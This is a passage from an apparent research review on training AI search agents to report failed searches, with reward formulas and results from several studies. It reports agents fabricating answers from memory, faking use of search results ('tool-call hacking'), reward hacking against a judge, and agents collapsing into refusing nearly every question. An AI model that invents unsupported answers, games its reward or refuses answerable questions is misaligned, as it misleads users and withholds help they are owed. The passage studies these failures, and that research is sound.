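An unfinished search earns no reward, so training discourages it as strongly as a wrong answer. An agent that is about to run out of turns does better to guess, because the guess might be right. Some reward schemes encourage guessing even more. Nong and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the reward if an attempt ends without an answer in the required format, so a wrong answer can score higher than no answer.

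*Search More, Think Less* excludes unsuccessful attempts that reach the turn limit, mainly to keep training stable. This may also unintentionally discourage guessing. In the example, a guess with a probability *p* of being right has an expected advantage of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1), or 2*p* − 1. This is negative if *p* is below one half, whereas running out of turns has no penalty. The agent might therefore learn to keep searching when it is unsure. It would not learn to report failure, though, because an abstention before the limit would still receive a reward of 0 and have the same advantage as a wrong answer. It would also get no practice in what to do at the limit, where many programs require an answer.

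When the context window is nearly full, Guo and colleagues' program forces the agent to answer by starting its reply with a note that includes the words "I will answer the original question now using the evidence already collected". This happened in 34.1% of training attempts, so the agent often practised answering when it had not chosen to stop. Some of that practice was probably useful, because an agent may keep going after it has enough evidence. But a lucky guess made with no evidence still earned a reward of 1.

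The scoring program sorted these answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so it could have rewarded an honest "not found" more than a wrong answer, but it gave both 0.

*WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined two of these treatments. It required an agent that used up its turns to give a final answer without tools, and it excluded attempts that exceeded the limits on context or time. Together with fixes for faulty tool calls and overlong replies, these changes raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 51.1% to 56.0%, but we can't tell how much the forced answers contributed.

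Liu and colleagues also removed training questions with reference answers such as "I cannot find the final answer", because they wanted answers that a program could verify. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it removes the questions on which abstaining would have earned a reward.

Nong and colleagues tried another option, restarting the search. If an attempt grew too long, their program deleted everything except the question and let the agent begin again, up to three times. Agents trained this way scored 1.9 percentage points higher on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, 2.3 points lower on xbench-DeepSearch and the same on a third benchmark. A restart might help an agent like Search-o1, which did not abandon a wrong conclusion about *Hafnia alvei*, but it also deletes any good evidence.

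None of these studies compared how often agents guessed under different treatments, so the effects described here follow from the reward formulas, not from experiments.

### Which studies measured unsupported answers?

None of the training studies in this section measured how often final answers lacked support. All seven studies in the table measured accuracy, and five also provide some related evidence:

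| Study | Main measure | Closest evidence on support |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Accuracy | One case study of three agents |
| Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy | Whether searches found the supporting documents |
| Kalyan and Andrews | Accuracy | Whether answers cited the correct document |
| Nong and colleagues | Accuracy | Whether notes preserved evidence from deleted pages |
| Guo and colleagues | Accuracy | None |
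| *Search More, Think Less* | Accuracy and report quality | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy | Whether answers cited the correct image |

Yen and colleagues measured unsupported claims, and SLIM had the lowest rate of the agents they compared. But SLIM was a set of tools and instructions for an existing model, so its result does not show whether training with more turns reduces fabrication.

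Liu and colleagues' results come closest to showing that training can make answers better supported as well as more accurate. They wrote 150 questions that each depend on a particular image, and asked the agent to cite the image behind its answer. After imitation training, the agent answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited the right image on only 4.7%. After reinforcement learning, these figures were 30.2% and 14.0%, so the share of correct answers that cited the right image rose from about a fifth to nearly half. Some of the other correct answers may also have been supported, since the agent may have seen the right image without citing it. Liu and colleagues did not vary the turn limit, so the improvement may be unrelated to it.

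Nong and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their training raised average accuracy across three benchmarks from 39.8% to 44.7%, and the share of attempts that ended in a valid answer from 87.6% to 99.9%. Subtracting accuracy from the valid-answer share suggests that valid but wrong answers rose from about 48% of attempts to about 55%. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks differ in size and some "valid" answers may have been abstentions. A wrong answer may also accurately repeat false information from a page. Still, the agent seems to have become both more accurate and more likely to give a wrong answer, because it had learned to answer almost every time.

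## Can an agent be trained to say that it did not find the answer?

An agent rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing by reporting a failed search, so an obvious remedy is to reward those reports too. Several teams have trained agents this way that abstain on many questions they would otherwise get wrong, while losing few correct answers. But the reward is hard to set. Agents in some experiments learned to refuse every question, while those in others refused hardly any.

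### Scores that give credit for abstaining

Accuracy counts an agent's correct answers as a share of all the questions, while precision counts them as a share of the questions it attempted. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the training method AWA-RL (for "abstention-aware"), combine the two in a score called RA-F1:

RA-F1 = 2 × precision × accuracy ÷ (precision + accuracy)

The score is low if either accuracy or precision is low. The table shows the score for three agents on 100 questions. The first two are the honest agent and the guesser from an earlier example, and the third answers only the five questions it is most sure of.

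| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| Guesses | 63 | 37 | 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Overcautious | 5 | 0 | 95 | 5% | 100% | 9.5% |

Accuracy puts the guesser first, and precision cannot separate the honest agent from the overcautious one. RA-F1 ranks them as most users probably would.

RA-F1 still rewards a good deal of guessing. Replacing an abstention with an answer raises the score, on average, whenever the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current score. An agent with an RA-F1 of 58% therefore gains from any answer that is more than 29% likely to be right. Someone looking up a drug dose would want the agent to answer only when it was much more likely to be right. These scores also don't measure whether evidence supports the answer.

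### A fixed reward sets a threshold

The ordinary outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so an answer with probability *p* of being right has an average reward of *p*. If abstaining is instead given a reward of *r*, the agent should answer only when *p* is greater than *r*. For example, if *r* is 0.3, the agent should abstain when its chance of being right is below 30%.

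A penalty for wrong answers has the same effect, as in the marking scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a wrong answer scores −λ and an abstention scores 0, the threshold is λ ÷ (1 + λ). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at one half, as does a reward of 0.5 for abstaining.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a penalty of 1 and three different rewards for abstaining. Their models receive retrieved documents along with the question and do not run their own searches. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions:

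| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

(The "correct" column is the remainder after wrong answers and abstentions.)

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it to 75% was a worse tradeoff, since it removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones. At this highest threshold, about 76% of the model's answers were right. A model with accurate confidence estimates would have done better, because it would have answered only when it was at least 75% likely to be right.

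The loss of correct answers was greater on multi-step questions. When Wei and colleagues gave the Llama model no credit for abstaining, it got 26.1% of MuSiQue questions right and 73.7% wrong. With a reward of 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, it got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong. This reduced wrong answers by more than three-quarters, but it also reduced correct answers by more than two-fifths.

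### Why a tiny reward can make an agent refuse everything

Search agents are harder to train this way. Zhang and colleagues tried several simple methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 20 turns per question. In some runs they applied reinforcement learning from scratch. In others, they first warmed the model up by having it imitate 5,000 successful searches by GPT-oss-120b, a larger open model. The results are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue:

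| Method | Abstained, from scratch | Accuracy, from scratch | Abstained, after warm-up | Accuracy, after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 30% unanswerable training questions | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent trained from scratch refused to answer almost every question. That reward should make an agent abstain only when its chance of success is below 1 in 20.

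The likely cause is the step in GRPO that divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times, gives seven wrong answers and abstains once. If abstaining earns 0.05 and a wrong answer earns 0, the mean is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165, so the abstention's advantage is (0.05 − 0.00625) ÷ 0.0165, or +2.65. The lucky guess in the earlier perfume example received the same advantage. A reward of 0.9 for abstaining would also give +2.65, because the mean and the standard deviation grow in proportion to the reward.

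Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec* that the size of the penalty cancels out completely in a group with no correct answers. It matters only in groups where at least one attempt succeeds, and an untrained agent has few of those. When they trained an agent with a penalty of 0.1, it was soon abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. They then stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and the agent responded gradually. As they raised the penalty from 0 to 0.2, abstention on questions whose evidence they had deleted rose from 31.3% to 44.9%.

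An agent that has collapsed into always abstaining may not recover. *KARL* (2026) points out that once every attempt in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are the same and learning stops.

Warm-up probably prevented the collapse because a more capable agent finds more correct answers, which beat abstentions in the comparison. The same explanation fits Wei and colleagues' models, which did not collapse. Those models had their documents from the start, and the Llama model could answer nearly half of the CRAG questions before training.

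But warm-up also seems to have kept the agent from learning from unanswerable questions. The agent had imitated only successful searches, so it may hardly ever have tried abstaining, and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. Adding refusals to the imitation data helped only a little. The agent trained by imitation abstained on 11% to 13% of questions, whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples.

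### AWA-RL pays more for abstaining on hard questions

AWA-RL makes the reward depend on the question. Before this stage of training, Zhang and colleagues measure how often an ordinary agent answers each question correctly. If its success rate is *p*, the base reward for abstaining is:

1 − *p*^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A low value makes abstaining less attractive, and at 0 abstaining earns nothing, as under the ordinary reward.

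| Past success rate | Reward for abstaining, γ = 1 | Reward for abstaining, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If an agent's current chance of answering correctly, *p*, equals its past success rate, it should answer when *p* > 1 − *p*^γ. With γ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. With γ = 0.2, it is about 0.245, because 0.245^0.2 is about 0.755, so the agent should attempt questions that it gets right only a quarter of the time.

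To prevent collapse, Zhang and colleagues also compare the share of abstentions in each batch with the share they would expect from the success rates. If the agent abstains too often, they lower the reward for abstaining, if necessary to −1. If it abstains too rarely, they raise the reward, to at most 1. Suppose they expect 20% abstentions and the agent abstains 60% of the time. The excess is 40 percentage points, half the largest possible, so a base reward of 0.24 falls halfway to −1, which is −0.38. Abstaining then earns less than the 0 given for a wrong answer. The reward has to be able to turn negative because merely shrinking it would have no effect in a group with no correct answers.

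The best results came from the warmed-up agent with γ = 0.2:

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 55.3% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 58.5% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 56.1% |

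(The "wrong" column is the remainder. Precision and RA-F1 are averages over the three sets of questions, so they differ slightly from what the other columns would give.)

Compared with the ordinary reward, AWA-RL raised precision by 10.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. RA-F1 rose by 2.9 points, or 5.2% in relative terms. The comparison with the fixed reward of 0.2 suggests more clearly that varying the reward helps. Both agents gave wrong answers to about 28% of questions, but the AWA-RL agent's share of correct answers was 4.1 points higher.

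The gains were uneven. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets, the agent abstained on 13.7% of questions and got 47% wrong. It abstained more often on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 34.1%, even though it got only 15% wrong there. Zhang and colleagues had removed the training questions that the agent never solved, which are the ones where abstaining is most clearly right.

The base reward can still encourage fabrication because it depends on how hard the question usually is, not on what the agent found this time. On a question that the agent gets right 90% of the time, abstaining earns 0.02. If its searches fail, a guess with a 3% chance of being right still has a higher expected reward.

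All of this comes from one 7-billion-parameter model answering questions from Wikipedia, and an outside test was discouraging. Yang and colleagues ran the released AWA-RL agent on questions whose evidence they had deleted. With a limit of four searches, it never abstained, partly because the limit ended about 60% of its attempts when it requested a fifth search. With a limit of eight, it still abstained only about 0.5% of the time. The agent had trained with up to 20 turns and five passages per search, while the test gave it three passages per search, which may explain some of the difference. The released version may also not be the one with the best results.

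### BAPO pays for abstaining only when every attempt fails

In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) first measured how ordinary training affects abstention. They told two agents to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they could not solve a question. Qwen2.5-7B, with no search training, did so 18.75% of the time. ReSearch, which another team had trained from the same model with a reward for correct answers, did so 3.65% of the time, although it still got nearly half of the questions wrong. The sample had only 80 questions, so the two agents abstained about 15 times and 3 times. But Yang and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained the same model with Search-R1's method. On questions whose evidence they had deleted, abstention fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

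BAPO uses the group of attempts that GRPO already collects, so it does not need to measure success rates in advance. The agent attempts each question eight times. If none of the attempts is correct, each "I don't know" receives a reward of 0.5. If even one is correct, "I don't know" receives no reward, on the assumption that the agent could have found the answer.

This makes the value of abstaining depend on what happens in the other attempts. Suppose all seven of them give an answer, each with a probability *p* of being right. Abstaining then earns 0.5 × (1 − *p*)⁷ on average, which is less than *p* once *p* exceeds about 15%. But if the other seven all abstain, none of them can be correct, and abstaining is the better choice until *p* reaches 50%. The more the agent abstains, the more abstaining pays. (This leaves out GRPO's rescaling.)

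Liu and colleagues therefore restrict when the reward applies:

- Early in training, they switch it off unless abstentions fall below 5%. Once accuracy on a separate set of questions has stopped improving for five steps, they switch it on.
- After that, they still withhold it on any question where the eight attempts produce at least four different answers, which they take as a sign that the agent is still exploring.
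- If no attempt is correct and none abstains, they collect up to two more groups of attempts before giving up on the question.

The early rule matters a great deal. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO abstained on 16.8% of questions and reached 44.8% accuracy. Without the first two restrictions, it abstained on 35.2% and accuracy fell to 37.8%. With a fixed reward of 0.5 on every question, it abstained on 53.1% and accuracy was 30.6%. But when abstaining was never rewarded in the early stage, the agent stopped doing it altogether and did not learn it again later.

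The rule about different answers is harder to defend. An agent that gives four different answers to the same question may be exploring, but it may also be making them up. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, described earlier, treats disagreement between the answers as a reason to abstain, whereas BAPO withholds the reward for abstaining in those cases. However, removing the rule made little difference to the results.

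Liu and colleagues tested BAPO on 725 questions from four multi-step sets. The agents trained with the ordinary reward never abstained, so their accuracy and precision are the same:

| Size of model | Accuracy and precision, ordinary reward | Accuracy, BAPO | Precision, BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.1% | 44.8% | 52.9% |
| 7 billion | 51.7% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.6% | 54.0% | 65.7% |

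The 7-billion-parameter agent lost about one percentage point of accuracy and gained six of precision. Its RA-F1, calculated from these averages, rose from 51.7% to about 53.9%, a slightly smaller gain than AWA-RL's. Unlike the AWA-RL agent, it abstained most on the hardest set, MuSiQue. Its accuracy and precision imply that it abstained on about 24% of MuSiQue questions and 6% to 13% of those in the other sets.

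The abstentions were also better than random. Between 75% and 77% were on questions that an agent of the same size trained with the ordinary reward also failed, judged over five attempts. That agent could have answered the rest.

BAPO has much the same limits as AWA-RL. It used Wikipedia and allowed only three tool calls. It also bases the reward for abstaining on whether other attempts were correct, so if one of the eight attempts guesses the right answer without evidence, the attempts that abstained get no reward.

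### Paying less for answers without evidence

Yang and colleagues address this by making the reward depend on what the agent retrieved. They train on questions for which they know the passage that states the answer. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved that passage and only 0.25 if it did not. A wrong answer costs 0.1, and abstaining on an answerable question earns 0. The threshold for answering is therefore:

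- 0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 9%, when the agent has the passage
- 0.1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.1), or about 29%, when it does not

They also delete the evidence for some training questions and give the agent a reward of 1 for abstaining on those questions. Abstaining is then the best response when the agent meets a question that it cannot answer from evidence.

A lucky guess still earns a positive reward, so the agent should guess if it remembers the answer fairly well. When Yang and colleagues gave all correct answers the full reward, instead of reducing it for lucky guesses, abstention and precision stayed within the normal variation between runs. Removing the penalty for wrong answers had a larger effect, cutting abstention to 20.6% on questions whose evidence had been deleted.

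The full method raised the abstention rate on these questions to 37.6%, compared with 1.4% for an agent trained on the same questions with the ordinary reward. Across seven standard sets of questions, its precision was higher (47.1% versus 37.2%), but its accuracy was lower (34.9% versus 36.5%).

But the untrained model already abstained on 49.2% of deleted-evidence questions, so the method restored only part of the abstention that ordinary training removes. The trained agent also abstained on 27.8% of the same questions when the evidence was still there. That is a difference of ten percentage points, which suggests that the agent was poor at detecting whether the evidence existed. (Salesforce's agent in DeepHalluBench showed no such ability, since it reported no answer at the same rate on both kinds of question.) A version of the trained agent based on Llama-3.1-8B did better, abstaining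 on 52.5% of the questions without evidence and 25.0% of those with it.

### Do these rewards teach agents to stop searching early?

Writing "I don't know" takes far less work than running ten more searches. If both lead to the same reward, an agent might learn to give up after very little effort.

One of BAPO's examples shows this. The question asks where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. An agent trained with the ordinary reward searched three times, decided without evidence that the director was Ralph Pappier, and answered "Shanghai", where Pappier was born. The BAPO agent searched once, found only other films about the Pampas and wrote "I DON'T KNOW". Liu and colleagues present this as a success, and it is the more honest reply. But the agent had two tool calls left and didn't use them to look for the director.

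The reward formulas do not recommend this. Suppose one more search has a probability *s* of settling the question, and the agent can still abstain if it fails. Searching earns *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × *r* on average, whereas abstaining now earns *r*. The gain from searching is:

*s* × (1 − *r*)

The gain from another search is never negative, because searching carries no penalty, but it can be tiny. If *s* is 10%, another search is worth 0.075 when abstaining earns 0.25, and only 0.01 when abstaining earns 0.9. An agent that keeps searching may also reach its turn limit without an answer, and then it may earn nothing. Early in training, extra searches rarely succeed, so the agent has little experience of being rewarded for persistence.

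Researchers have tried several ways to keep agents from abstaining when they should keep searching. BAPO delays most of the reward for abstaining so that the agent has time to learn to search first. AWA-RL lowers that reward through the courage factor. Zhang and colleagues add a separate reward for citing documents that cover each step of the question, which gives the agent a reason to keep looking for them. In one of their examples, the agent had to find the total length of highways in a Chinese city. It identified the city as Nanjing but found only the density of its road network. It briefly turned this into a total of 338 km, then noticed that no page gave such a figure, and after six searches answered "not enough information".

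Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues train their agent to imitate recorded searches, and they keep an example of abstaining only if it includes at least three searches. During reinforcement learning, the agent gets a bonus for retrieving the passage with the answer and the pages that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it encourages searching without changing the threshold for answering. Removing the bonus had little effect on the main agent, probably because the imitation stage had already taught it to keep searching.

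Their agent averaged 2.7 searches per question, with a limit of four, compared with 2.5 for Search-R1, so learning to abstain did not make it search less on average. That average covers all questions, so it could hide some early refusals. Even when Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it still abstained on only 0.1% of questions with deleted evidence.

Training could easily overcorrect, because agents also waste searches when they already have what they need. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that a fixed penalty for each search made their agent skip searches it needed until training collapsed, so they penalise searches only after accuracy has stopped improving.

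A more direct test of early refusal would make an agent continue searching on the questions where it abstained. The nearest evidence comes from comparing agents. Search-R1 correctly answered 22% of the questions that Yang and colleagues' Qwen agent refused, close to the share of BAPO's refusals that another agent could have answered. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so in these tests a similar agent could have found the answer to at most about a quarter of the refused questions.

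## Can checks on the evidence prevent fabricated answers?

An agent that has learned to abstain on some questions may still answer others from memory. Checks on the evidence address this more directly, and developers can apply them during training, while the agent searches, or once it has an answer. Several checks make agents more accurate, and a simple change to the search tool nearly stopped some models from answering without evidence. But most studies measured only accuracy, so they don't show how many unsupported answers the checks prevented.

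### Searches that make no difference to the answer

An agent can run a search and then ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. The usual rewards depend only on the agent's final answer and the format of its text, so an agent can earn all of them by making well-formed searches and answering from memory.

Ma and colleagues describe two signs that a search agent is not using what its tools return. The first is that it keeps using the same tool. When they retrained DeepResearcher, a search agent from another team, with a wider set of tools, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. This is weak evidence by itself, because the agent may still have read the search results. The second, more direct sign is that changing the results makes no difference to what the agent writes. When they replaced the text of a result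 with the single word "content", DeepResearcher often wrote that it had found the information anyway.

Their remedy makes the agent state, after every result, whether the result was helpful. If it was, the agent must also list the passages it used. Training then averages three rewards:

1. **Citation.** A step earns 1 if the statement is consistent and the listed passages exist, and −1 otherwise.
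2. **Sensitivity to evidence.** The agent earns more if its verdict changes when the evidence changes.
3. **Answer.** Early in training, this depends mostly on whether the cited passages support the answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. As accuracy improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

For the second reward, the program first records the probability *q* that the model will call a result helpful. If the model called it helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic and measures the new probability, *q*′. The reward is *q* − *q*′. Suppose the perfume agent is 90% likely to call Spears's biography helpful. The reward is 0.7 if that probability falls to 20% when a passage about volcanoes replaces the cited text, and zero if it stays at 90%. If the model called the result unhelpful, the program instead inserts an invented passage that looks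 relevant, and the reward is *q*′ − *q*.

This tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence, but not whether its answer does. An agent could correctly call the biography helpful and still answer "McComb" from memory. The third reward partly addresses this problem, but it gives less weight to support as the agent becomes more accurate.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. On MuSiQue, it answered 34.1% correctly, compared with 26.5% for DeepResearcher. The average gain across all seven question sets was about seven percentage points. Some of this gain may come from the GPT-5 trajectories that the agent first learned to imitate, although imitation alone gave only 45.5% on HotpotQA. Without the reward for answer support, training became unstable and often collapsed.

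In the test with the word "content", the new agent wrote that the result was unhelpful and that it would try another tool. That is the right response, but Ma and colleagues show only one example and don't report how often each agent responded this way. They also did not count unsupported answers.

### Rewarding reasoning that follows from the results

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents use their evidence. This team, mostly at Amazon, is not the one behind SAGE. They checked three links in each trajectory: whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether each thought after a search follows from the results, and whether the answer follows from the last thought.

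The second link is the closest to support in the sense used here. A language model judges whether the agent's thought is based on the retrieved text, and marks the thought as unfaithful if it ignores the text, contradicts it or adds unsupported claims. Unfaithfulness in this sense is broader than hallucination, because an agent that ignores a page has not necessarily invented anything.

An agent's accuracy was a poor guide to how faithful its thoughts were. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 and another agent, DeSA, had almost the same accuracy (43.3% and 42.4%), but the judge found 56.4% of Search-R1's thoughts faithful and only 16.0% of DeSA's. A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting scored 23.6% on faithfulness. It often moved to its next query without discussing what it had just read.

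Xu and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a small reward for faithfulness, using a method they call VERITAS. A correct answer has a weight of 1, faithful use of results has a weight of 0.05, and an optional check that the answer appears in the last thought has a weight of 0.02. The table shows the version without the optional check:

| Questions | Accuracy, Search-R1 | Accuracy, VERITAS | Faithful thoughts, Search-R1 | Faithful thoughts, VERITAS |
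|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.7% | 44.5% | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.1% | 42.3% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| MuSiQue | 20.1% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| Bamboogle | 42.5% | 45.6% | 65.1% | 74.4% |
| Average of all seven sets | 43.1% | 44.7% | 60.8% | 69.7% |

Faithfulness improved by nine percentage points on average without loss of accuracy. It rose most on simple questions, by 17 points on one set, and hardly at all on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

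These figures are less reliable because the model that judged the trained agent had also rewarded it during training. Xu and colleagues had trained this smaller judge to copy Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from ordinary Search-R1 trajectories. An agent trained against a judge may learn to write text that the judge wrongly accepts, and detecting this would require a different judge or a person.

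When Xu and colleagues rewarded faithfulness from the start of training, the faithfulness score rose to 76.6%, but accuracy was 43.3% instead of 44.7%. They call this reward hacking, and their main method therefore rewards only correct answers at first. But the gain in faithfulness may have been real. If so, a user worried about invented answers might prefer that version, since its accuracy was still about the same as Search-R1's.

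### Three ways to make an agent reconsider

ReSeek, a search agent from Li and colleagues, who also built the FictionalHot benchmark, writes "Yes" or "No" after each search to say whether the results were useful. If it writes "No", it must search again instead of answering, and the program leaves the rejected results out of its context. During training, a separate relevance model scores the results against the reference answer, and the agent earns a reward if its verdict matches that score.

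This could work badly for multi-step questions. The agent needs the perfume page to identify Britney Spears, but the page doesn't mention McComb. A relevance model that compares the page with the reference answer might rate it useless.

The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 37.7% across eight sets of questions, compared with 34.2% for Search-R1, but it did worse than Search-R1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (38.2% against 41.4%). For a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the relevance model lowered the average from 31.2% to 25.9%, below Search-R1's 28.8%. So making an agent judge its searches doesn't seem to help unless it also learns to judge them well.

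Li and colleagues classed 40% to 50% of the verdicts as helpful and usually under 25% as harmful. They did not count unsupported answers, and the agent's instructions do not mention abstaining.

**WebSeer learns from examples of corrected mistakes.** In *WebSeer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model propose answers and a second copy check them with the same tools. They kept the trajectories in which the checker's verdicts were right and the model eventually reached the correct answer, then trained their agent to imitate those trajectories.

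In the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent could submit up to 20 answers per attempt. After each submission, the program scored the answer by how closely it matched the reference and showed the agent the result. The reward shrank with each submission, so if the discount were 10%, a correct answer would earn 0.9 on the first submission and 0.73 on the third.

When the 14-billion-parameter agent could submit only one answer in training, it got 67.3% of HotpotQA questions right. When it could submit repeatedly, it got 70.9%, and it made about eight tool calls in both cases. In the test, every agent could submit only one answer, so the gain did not come from extra guesses. But repeated submission could encourage guessing, because a wrong guess in training brings useful feedback that no real user would provide. He and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we can't tell whether this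 happened.

**FALCA tries to disprove its answers.** *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to search for candidate answers and others, called Falsifiers, to challenge them. Each Falsifier runs on the same model but has its own context. It receives one candidate, the question's conditions and a summary of the research so far, then searches for evidence against the candidate. It returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", along with its sources and suggestions for what to search next. Even if a Falsifier finds nothing against a candidate, the candidate may survive only if there is direct support for the main conditions.

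In one example, the question asked for an Indian sportsperson, and the first candidate, Joseph G Abraham, matched the clues about an award and a gold medal. The Falsifier found that he was born after India's independence and had won his medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital city. Both facts violated the question's conditions, so the searching agent dropped him and found the correct answer, Tulsidas Balaram. Search-o1 needed this kind of check when it kept its first conclusion about *Hafnia alvei*.

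Dou and colleagues tested the Falsifier with and without extra training, using Qwen3.5-4B:

| Benchmark | No Falsifier | Falsifier, no extra training | Falsifier and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32.7% | 39.0% | 56.0% |
| GAIA | 65.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% |
| DeepSearchQA | 62.6% | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 45.0% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| WideSearch | 53.9% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Average | 51.8% | 55.5% | 64.7% |

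Without training, the Falsifier added 3.7 points on average. More than half of that gain came from WideSearch, which asks for long lists of facts instead of one hidden answer. The GAIA score fell. Training added another 9.2 points. When Dou and colleagues removed the Falsifier from the full system, the average fell to 52.8%, which suggests that the trained agent relied on it heavily.

These scores also measure only whether answers were right. A Falsifier probably removes some unsupported answers, but if it rejects an agent's best candidate, the agent might guess another.

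### A search tool that can report failure

Search tools normally return the closest passages they have, even if none is relevant, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. Chandradevan and colleagues changed the tool instead of the agent. For the questions whose evidence they had removed, the tool could return the message "No reliable results were found for this query" instead of passages, with a note that the index might not contain the information.

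They tested this on models exactly as released, with no training. They also tried an instruction in the prompt to answer "unknown" if the results contained no supporting evidence. The table shows what happened on 300 multi-step questions from HotpotQA:

| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, instruction in prompt | Abstained, tool reports failure | Wrong, ordinary tool | Wrong, tool reports failure |
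|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3% | 17.7% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3% | 51.0% | 100% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 47.3% | 80.3% | 48.7% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 16.7% | 4.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 4.7% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 0.7% | 97.0% | 95.0% |

(The other attempts ended in a correct answer from memory or no usable answer.)

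Unlike the studies above, this one counts unsupported answers, because no passage the agents saw contained the answer. The effect was very large for the first three agents. Qwen3-8B searched again, averaging 4.1 searches instead of 1.4, and then nearly always abstained.

Search-R1 also searched more, 5.2 times on average instead of 3.5, but answered anyway. In 72% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a finding that was not in its search results, as in the earlier example about Polonius.

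Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory regardless of what the tool reported. The instruction in the prompt worked better for them. It cut Opus's wrong answers by 5.7 percentage points, but it also cut its correct answers from memory by 12.3 points, so about two-thirds of the answers Opus withheld were right. On questions whose evidence was still in the index, the instruction raised Opus's accuracy from 58.3% to 61.7%.

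The wording of the message mattered too. Averaged over the three agents that responded well and over both sets of questions, abstention was:

- 24% with the ordinary tool
- 29% with the usual passages and a warning that they might be irrelevant
- 79% with an empty list of results, or with a bare code meaning "no result"
- 84% with the explanation
- 93% with the explanation and a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown"

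The warning did little, probably because the agents could still read the passages and drew answers from them. When a search appears to have failed, withholding the results may therefore work better than adding a warning.

### The tool has to recognise a failed search

In those tests, the tool always knew when the evidence was missing, because Chandradevan and colleagues had removed it. A real tool would have to work this out from the results. They tried several detectors, with these results for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA:

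| How the tool detects failure | Unanswerable questions where it reported failure | Answerable questions where it wrongly did so | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports failure | 0% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Pattern of the search engine's scores | 37.0% | 7.0% | 25.7% |
| Relevance model, strict limit on false alarms | 39.3% | 6.0% | 32.0% |
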